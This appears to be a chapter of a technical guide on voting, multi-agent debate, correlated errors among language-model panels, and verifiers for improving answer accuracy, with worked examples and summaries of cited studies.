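A real set of questions contains some the model usually gets right and some it usually gets wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and p is 0.8 for half the questions and 0.4 for the other half.

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 1 |
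| Hard half | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.213 | 0 |
| All questions | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.604 | 0.500 |

Accuracy peaks at five votes, and by seventeen it is slightly lower than with one. The first few votes help the easy half a lot, but that half soon has little left to gain, while the hard half keeps getting worse. By the formula for adding two votes, another pair raises overall accuracy only while 0.16ᴹ × 0.6 is larger than 0.24ᴹ × 0.2. That holds only for M = 1 and M = 2, the steps from one vote to three and from three to five.

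Chen and colleagues derive a general formula for the best number of votes. If a is the share of easy questions, p₁ the base accuracy on them and p₂ the base accuracy on hard ones, then for mixtures where accuracy rises and then falls,

N* = 2 × ln[(a/(1 − a)) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))]

This gives 5.4 here, which rounds to five. (Another theorem in the paper, as printed, would have accuracy rise for ever in this example, but its conditions contradict both this formula and the exact calculation.)

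They also found this pattern when they tested GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice tests, including 500 fact-checking questions from AVERITEC. Accuracy on AVERITEC first rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls per question from 2 to 1,000. It rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. The textbook's claim that accuracy always improves with more samples is therefore wrong in general, although it holds when nearly all the questions are easy in this sense.

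A developer can look for this problem in her pilot by drawing 20 samples for each question. The share of questions whose most frequent answer is correct roughly estimates the accuracy that unlimited voting would achieve. She can also pick groups of three or five from the same samples to see how well smaller votes would have done, without paying for more calls.

Voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions in a test and still raise average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a single-author preprint, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, a 64-way vote lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2%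 to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. The count of harmed questions overstates the harm to users, since a fall from 3% to zero counts the same as a fall of 47 points. But the results show that a small rise in the average can hide large changes in both directions.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

Recent models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), a small single-author study, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 20 samples improved the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by only 0.4 points, or one of the 250 test questions.

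Loo concludes that voting is now mostly a waste of money, since fifteen samples cost about fifteen times as much as one. The same results look better to someone who cares about errors, because voting cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate from 2% to 0.4%, removing four errors in five. That is a large effect if it is real, but it is based on only a few questions because so few errors were left.

A larger study, also a single-author preprint, found a smaller benefit. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per question from eight openly available models, four of which wrote out long reasoning before answering. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.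 On four other benchmarks, it removed about 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

Loo also found that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond fifteen samples, and attributes the drop to occasional bad samples on questions the model already solved. Such samples are unlikely to lower accuracy when votes are counted. In Althoubi's data, the probability that a vote gave the wrong answer to a question the model mostly got right was at most 0.2% for every combination of model and benchmark. But Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. The drop may have come from that model's mistakes, from hard questions, or from chance.

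### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of samples that agree with the returned answer also gives a measure of confidence, without any further sampling. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, answers with a larger share were more likely to be correct.

Suppose again that there are two possible answers and that p is 0.6 for every question. Each additional vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A four-to-one vote is a lead of three, so the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. After a unanimous vote of five, the probability is 88%. In the mixture of easy and hard questions, which has the same average accuracy, a unanimous vote of five is right only 81% of the time. Nearly all the unanimous mistakes come from the hard questions, where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

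Researchers usually measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, and found that agreement had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other benchmarks.

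Despite those good scores, agreement can be a poor guide on hard questions. Bahuguna looked at the GPQA Diamond questions on which the samples agreed most. The most common answer was right on only 52.5% of them for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3-8B it was right on 28.6%, barely better than picking one of the four options at random. A developer should therefore use her pilot to find out how often unanimous answers are right, rather than assume that five matching votes are almost certainly correct.

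### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number or a letter, but harder to count in free text, because two samples can express the same answer in different words. The semantic entropy method (Farquhar et al., 2024) groups samples by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model can judge this. "It opened in 1932" and "The opening was in 1932" belong together, but "It opened in the 1930s" does not belong with them, because it does not imply the exact year.

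If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

summed over all the groups. The simplest estimate of P(c) is the share of samples in the group. Suppose that, of ten samples about the opening of a bridge, six mean 1932, three mean 1931 and one means 1934. Then H is about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten meant the same year and 2.30 if each gave a different one. A high value is a warning that the model may be making up the answer.

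Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that every sample repeats, because the entropy is then zero, as it is for a fact the model knows well. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that measured this with fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for errors that all the samples shared. The 0.46 is worse than chance because samples sometimes disagree slightly when the answer is correct, which makes the correct answer look less certain than the repeated error.

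Later work has looked for better signals than agreement, such as the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, the length of its reasoning, or a trained combination of several measures. Althoubi weighted samples by such signals in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than an ordinary vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and ordinary votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. A trained combination of six signals also did no better than agreement alone at separating right answers from wrong ones on benchmarks it had not seen in training.

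Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave its chosen letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely letter. By that point the written reasoning has determined the answer, so these samples look about as confident as the rest. However, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which votes weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than unweighted ones.

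### Returning one piece of free text

The same grouping makes it possible to vote on free text. The system groups the samples by meaning and returns one answer from the largest group. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that voting could extend to open text given a good test of whether two answers agree. Loo instead gave all the samples to a language model and asked it to pick the most consistent one. This method is easier to build, but nobody can check the count, and the model may pick an answer because it is well written.

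Both approaches work best for short answers. Suppose a biography contains ten details, and each sample gives the most common version of each detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then a sample gives the most common version of all ten only 35% of the time, and two samples both do so about 12% of the time. Most of the biographies would end up in groups of their own, even though the samples agree on most details. For long answers, it makes more sense to compare individual claims.

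### Debate between models

In a vote, the samples never influence one another. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model (or several different models) answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the system usually takes a vote. Debate is meant to help a model correct its mistakes by showing it better arguments.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much the discussion adds to the vote. They used five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, with three forms of debate that lasted two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy.

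| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote of five without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, the vote scored higher than every form of debate. It also used only five responses, compared with fifteen for a two-round debate among five copies of the model. For Qwen, the difference in scores came entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate 84%. Without that test, the vote and the best debate both scored about 73% for Qwen, while the vote stayed about two points ahead for Llama. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate scored almost the same on the two benchmarks tested.

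Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of debate. Each agent keeps a tally of points for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, it adds one point for each answer its peers gave. Suppose an agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, each also right with probability 0.6. On average it adds three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the right answer's expected share stays at 0.6. That share may rise or fall in an individual debate, but its average across debates does not change. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

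This also suggests why debate can do worse than a vote. Voting improves accuracy because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. After agents read one another's answers, they are more likely to be right or wrong together, so the final vote can correct fewer mistakes.

The agents in this model consider only how many of their peers gave each answer. Real language models also read their peers' reasoning, so debate should raise accuracy if sound arguments persuade them more often than bad ones. In these experiments, however, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round. The language models tested were fairly small, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument.

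Researchers who favour debate also stress the value of diverse agents. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On questions from professional medicine, the best debate scored 84.2%, against 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, with a similar mix of roles, the vote scored 93.7%, against 89.0% for debate. All the agents were the same model with different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate between different models would do better.

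Two rule changes made debate more accurate. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority of the previous round. In the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B averaged between 74% and 76%, slightly below the 76.9% from an ordinary vote. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 84% only when the experimenters used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. A working system has no answer key, so it needs another way to recognise correct answers to get a similar benefit.

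## Why extra votes stop helping when models share errors

Voting corrects a mistake only if most voters avoid it. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, but language models learn from much of the same text and often fail on the same questions. Nine votes may therefore provide little more information than two independent ones. A developer can run a pilot to estimate how much the extra votes add before paying for them at scale.

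### Computing the correlation

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and each gets 150 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 30% of 30% of the questions, which is 45. In the pilot, both were wrong on 87.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 287 | 63 |
| A wrong | 63 | 87 |

The error correlation, ρ, puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two models always fail together. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, and b is the share of questions that both get wrong,

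ρ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

In this example, ρ is (0.174 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.4. With more than two voters, the developer computes ρ for every pair and takes the average. A pilot of ordinary size is enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the 36 pairs in a panel of nine models, and the result was stable by about 200 questions.

Samples from a single model are correlated too. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, p is 0.8 for half of the questions and 0.4 for the rest. The model draws each sample independently, but all samples for a hard question share the lower p, so across the whole set ρ is about 0.17.

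### The effective number of votes

Count a wrong vote as 1 and a right vote as 0. If every voter has error rate e, one vote has variance e(1 − e). The share of wrong votes among K voters has variance

e(1 − e)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where the term in ρ appears because each vote tends to move with the other K − 1. For n independent votes, the variance would be e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

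n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Nine voters at ρ = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1.

| Voters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, going from five voters to 25 adds less than half a vote.

The effective number of votes measures how steady the vote is, and a steady vote can still be wrong. In the mixture of easy and hard questions, going from five votes to unlimited votes raises the effective number from three to six but lowers accuracy from 63% to 50%. A developer should therefore use the effective number to decide whether more votes are worth testing, then check the results against the pilot's answer key to see whether they help.

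### A common cause limits any number of voters

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, explain the limit with a model of yes-or-no questions. On each question, voter j has a hidden score

Zⱼ = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξⱼ

U is the same for all voters and represents whatever makes the question easy or misleading for all of them. The term ξⱼ is random variation specific to voter j. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between any two voters' scores. A voter errs when its score falls below a threshold τ, set so that this happens with probability e.

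With unlimited voters, individual luck averages out and only U matters. If √r × U is below τ, each voter is more likely than not to err, so the majority is wrong. The probability of this is

Φ(τ/√r), where τ = Φ⁻¹(e)

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible rule for combining the votes cannot get below this floor.

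Suppose each voter is wrong 30% of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.4. The hidden scores then have a correlation of about 0.61, which is higher because turning scores into right or wrong loses information. Even with unlimited voters, the majority would still be wrong 25% of the time, so voting would remove only a sixth of the errors. At an error correlation of 0.1, that limit would be about 10%. In real panels, accuracy varies between voters and error correlation varies between pairs of voters, so these figures are only rough guides.

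### Choosing the same wrong answer

As with samples from one model, errors shared between models do the most harm when they fall on the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed on an average of 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

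More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. On HELM, when both models were one standard deviation above the average accuracy, their agreement was about 13 points higher. Being from the same company added only 2 points. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the effect. When the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of errors as models improve.

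Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models give more similar answers. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Their similarity measure uses the probability each model gives to each option and corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. (Two independent models that are 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions.) Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The models are from early 2025 or before, but the finding is a reason not to expect shared errors to go away as models improve.

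Sometimes almost every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On seven of the questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

### Panels compared with their best member

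A developer can use a pilot test to find the most accurate model and run it alone, so a panel is worth its cost only if it beats that model. Four studies from 2026 compare panels with the most accurate single model.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families (groups of models with the same developer and a similar design), including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On the main test, MNLI, the average correlation between models' errors (ρ) was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached 94% accuracy, but the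 panel reached 72%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. The models answered from memory, without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges that compare a solution with a reference answer, then tried all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families, and gave more weight to the more accurate ones.

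| | Voters | Vote | Best single voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best panel | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Bugaud, VQAv2 | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Bugaud, GQA | 17 | 64.0% | 64.3% |

The largest gain over the best voter is 0.4 points, and the largest loss is 6.5. The best small panel's 0.06-point gain could easily be due to chance, even with almost 65,000 judgments.

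Shared errors only partly explain the losses. In the Colombian test, the vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6%. It scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, partly because votes from models with less than 60% accuracy counted equally. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is true only for someone who already knows which model is best.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. This figure, called coverage, is weak evidence of knowledge here, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would have a coverage of 98.7%.

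Bugaud's results show how a large family of related models can outvote a correct answer. Five of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, which Bugaud calls misleading, the best model was right but the vote was wrong, so the vote's score on them is 0% by definition. On another 7.1% of questions, the best model was wrong but some other model was right, and the vote scored 31%. Compared with the best model, the vote lost about 2.0 points of overall accuracy on the first group and gained about 2.2 on the second, so it was barely more accurate overall.

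### Seven samples from one checker

The largest reported drop in accuracy comes from voting over samples of a single model. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked models to check worked solutions to simple linear equations. Some solutions contained unusual but valid steps, such as doubling both sides, and some of these also contained an error. On these altered solutions, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy at judging whether the final answer was right fell from 76.3% with one response to 32.0% with a vote of seven. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning fell by similar amounts.

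Mazdarani and Toxtli argue that the models consistently mistake unfamiliar steps for errors, and that voting reinforces the mistake. That fits the theory but can't explain the whole fall. A vote of seven gives a wrong result only if at least four of the samples are wrong. Since 68% of the results were wrong, at least 39% of the samples must have been wrong. The samples were therefore right at most 61% of the time, compared with 76% for the single response, so at least 15 percentage points of the fall must come from worse samples. The samples may have been worse because the experimenters drew them at a temperature of 0.3 but generated the single response without randomness. The study reports only single runs, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

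### Choosing voters that make different errors

Models from different families usually have less correlated errors than models from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, measured this for 21 judge configurations, and Kohli and Bugaud report similar comparisons.

| Average ρ | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 |
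| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Nine voters at ρ = 0.53 count as 1.7 independent votes, and at 0.34 they count as 2.4. Changing families therefore helps, but the voters remain far from independent. It also doesn't reliably lower the correlation. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. The developer should calculate ρ for the models she plans to use, since their names may be a poor guide to it.

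Varying the prompt seems to help less than adding a model from another family. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the labels, the effective number of independent votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. But all nine models received the same new prompt in each test, so these tests reveal little about giving each voter a different one. *SynthAVE* is more relevant and concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family. Even retraining a model with a different random seed leaves much of the correlation in place. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

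Another source of evidence should help most when every voter lacks the same fact. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two referred to a resolution that the models had not been given, and one depended on a court ruling from after their training. More votes from memory could not supply those documents, but a search might. These examples support using search, but they don't measure how much it would lower ρ. Voters that all read the same search results could also share any errors in them.

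Better ways of combining votes recover only part of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Bugaud held a vote within each model family and then between families, so that five Qwen2.5 models no longer had five votes. This raised the score on misleading VQAv2 questions from 0% to 26%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, because weak families gained influence along with strong ones. A milder correction that also gave better families more weight improved on the ordinary weighted vote by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three of Bugaud's tests.

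### Selecting voters by what they add

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be a better addition than a more accurate one. In their example from a medical test, a mixed group averaging 72% accuracy answered correctly, while a group of GPT models averaging 81% mostly repeated the same mistake.

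When a panel of three votes on a yes-or-no question, the third vote affects the result only if the first two voters disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 500 questions in a pilot. Candidate C is right on 85% of all 500 questions and candidate D on 75%, but on the 100 where the first two disagree, C is right on 50 and D on 70. Adding D therefore gives the panel 20 more correct answers than adding C, even though C is more accurate overall.

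Turkmen and colleagues generalise this with mutual information, which measures how much the votes reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. Their method builds the panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose vote provides the most information beyond the votes already in the panel. With the same number of calls, it did better than picking the most accurate models on two question-answering tests and one test of film reviews. As with any configuration, the developer should check the chosen panel on the questions she set aside.

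Removing a voter can also improve accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. Six of the nine possible removals improved accuracy.

### When a vote is still worth taking

Voting works well when a model has mostly learned a task but makes occasional mistakes. After Mazdarani and Toxtli trained Qwen3-14B on altered solutions, a single response correctly identified the first wrong step, or reported that there was none, 44.9% of the time. A vote among seven responses was correct 81.7% of the time. Training seems to have replaced a consistent misunderstanding with errors that varied from sample to sample.

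A mixed panel can also beat all its members even when their errors are highly correlated. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they were more accurate than any one of them. A panel also protects developers from relying on a poor model when they have no pilot, or when their questions differ from those in the pilot. In the Colombian test, the vote was better than 11 of the 15 models.

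Disagreement within a panel, like disagreement among samples, is a useful warning of error even when voting doesn't improve accuracy. On Kohli's main test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% when at least one dissented. The 9.1% error rate on unanimous votes shows that the models share errors, because nine independent voters would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

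## Adding a verifier that accepts or rejects an answer

A verifier can sometimes remove an error that every voter makes, which voting can't do. A verifier is anything that takes a finished answer and accepts, rejects or scores it, such as a set of software tests, a database lookup or another model. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. But in practice verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so a developer needs to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct.

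### What an acceptance is worth

A verifier's true-accept rate, β, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The developer can measure both on her pilot, where she knows which answers are right.

Let p be the base accuracy, the probability that a single sample is correct. A share βp of all answers is correct and passes the check, and a share α(1 − p) is wrong and passes anyway. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

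βp / (α(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) × Λ, where Λ = β/α

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ.

Suppose a model has a base accuracy of 0.7, and its verifier has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. In a thousand answers, the results are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (700) | 630 | 70 |
| Wrong (300) | 90 | 210 |

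The odds that an answer is correct are 700 to 300, or 2.33, before the check. Λ is 3, so the odds after an acceptance are 7, and 87.5% of accepted answers are correct. The verifier accepts 72% of all answers. If the system withholds the rest, its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 30% to 12.5%, but it also loses 70 correct answers.

Reducing false acceptances usually helps more than accepting more of the correct answers. If this verifier accepted every correct answer, the accuracy of accepted answers would rise only to 88.6%. If it accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, accuracy would rise to 95.5%. Verifiers with the same Λ can accept different shares of answers. A stricter verifier with β = 0.45 and α = 0.15 also has a Λ of 3, but it accepts only 36% of answers.

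The false-accept rate is also the harder of the two to measure, because only wrong answers provide evidence about it. A pilot of 500 questions at 70% accuracy contains 150 wrong answers, so an estimated α of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The accuracy of accepted answers could then plausibly be from 85% to 90%.

The wrong answers in the pilot should come from the model the developer plans to use. As Aksu notes, the odds formula assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the model's, given whether the answer is correct. A verifier that rejects nearly all random nonsense may still accept most of a good model's plausible mistakes.

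### Trying again after a rejection

Instead of withholding a rejected answer, the system can draw a new sample and check that one, up to a limit of N attempts. Each attempt produces a correct, accepted answer with probability a = βp and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = a + α(1 − p). The verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and an accepted answer is correct with probability a/s. The probability of returning a correct answer is therefore

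(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves this formula and extends it to systems that mix several models. The formula gives the same result whether the system returns the first accepted answer or picks at random among all accepted answers, so continuing after an acceptance has no benefit. In the example, a is 0.63 and s is 0.72.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
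|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer returned | 63.0% | 80.6% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Wrong answer returned | 9.0% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Answer withheld | 28.0% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 91.0% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

With more samples, coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, approaches 100%. But the system returns only one answer, and the verifier can't separate the correct answers it accepts from the wrong ones. Retrying lets the system return an answer where it would otherwise have withheld one, but the odds that a returned answer is correct stay at 7 to 1. The share of correct answers therefore can't exceed a/s, or 87.5%.

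With a single attempt, adding the verifier lowers the share of correct answers the system returns from 70% to 63%. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent (a model that edits code over many steps) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of issues without a verifier, but 25.1% when the system submitted only patches that a verifier scored above 0.5. This measure counts a withheld patch as a failure, so the result matters less to a developer who would rather have no patch than a bad one.

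The table assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always answers 70% of questions correctly and invents a different wrong answer on each attempt at the other 30%, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. With one attempt, the system returns 63% correct answers and 9% wrong ones and withholds 28%, as before. But each retry on an unknown question gives another invented answer a 30% chance of passing. After three attempts, the system returns correct answers to 69.9% of questions and wrong answers to 19.7%. With unlimited attempts, it returns 70% correct and 30% wrong, the same as with no verifier. A developer who wants to reduce errors should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejections as a reason to withhold an answer.

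Real questions fall somewhere between these two cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Using the measured rates, Iyengar calculates a coverage of 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Thousands of attempts raise coverage to 98%, but a majority vote returns the correct answer only about 43% of the time. The formula holds for each question separately, so a developer should apply it to each question in her pilot and average the results.

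### What can serve as a verifier

The most reliable verifiers execute something or look it up exactly, for example by running a program against tests, repeating a calculation or comparing a quoted price with a database. These checks usually take little compute and aren't affected by the model's misconceptions, but they cover only what someone has specified. Iyengar compared the standard tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with a more thorough set. The standard tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but only 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B.

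Few factual claims have an exact test, so a system may have to search for documents and check whether they support the answer. The automatic judge in HalluHard works this way. Retrieval can supply information that the model lacks, but it also introduces errors. If the search misses the right document, the verifier may reject a true answer, which lowers β. If it finds a page that repeats a popular falsehood, the verifier may accept a wrong answer, which raises α. The system also needs something to read the documents, usually another language model.

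Developers can train a verifier to score new answers if they have many examples with known answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained one to score complete solutions to school mathematics problems, using labels based on the final answer. These labels are easy to produce when an answer key exists, but they mark a solution as good even if it reaches the right number by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on labels for each step. Such a verifier can show where a solution goes wrong, but the labels take far more work to produce.

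A trained scorer can seem better than it is when tested across many questions at once, because it may give high scores to easy questions rather than to correct answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the patch verifier's scores separated right patches from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79 across all issues. The AUROC was 0.75 when Iyengar compared only patches for the same issue, as a system must when it chooses among several attempts.

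A general language model can also act as a judge if the developer describes the task in a prompt. This requires no training and works for almost any subject, but the judge may be too lenient. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on solutions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote for MATH-500. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. That gives a Λ of 1.8, which in the running example would raise accuracy from 70% to about 81%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more judges would repeat many of the same mistakes.

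Having the model check its own answer is the easiest option to set up, but also the most likely to repeat the model's errors.

### Accepting an answer or picking the highest score

If a verifier gives scores, the system can accept any answer above a minimum score, or draw several samples and return the one with the highest score. The accuracy of the second method, often called best-of-N, depends on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are.

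Suppose two verifiers, A and B, each sort a thousand answers into three groups.

| Score | Answers | Correct with A | Correct with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 190 | 150 |
| Middle | 520 | 440 | 480 |
| Low | 280 | 70 | 70 |

If the system accepts answers with high and middle scores, the two verifiers do equally well, since 630 of the 720 accepted answers are correct with either one. But with many samples per question, at least one will almost always get a high score. If the questions are equally hard, picking the highest-scoring answer then gives 95% accuracy with verifier A and only 75% with verifier B. Verifier B gives its highest scores to some especially convincing wrong answers, and drawing more samples makes one of them more likely to appear.

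In Iyengar's measurements, picking the highest-scoring solution worked better on one test, and accepting or rejecting solutions with a judge worked better on another. The scores came from Weaver, which combines the scores of many judges and trained scorers. On MATH-500, picking the solution with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, while accepting or rejecting solutions with a judge gave about 81%. On the science test GPQA, picking the highest score gave about 43%, while a single judge's verdict gave 46% to 49%. A developer can compare the two methods on her pilot using the same samples and scores.

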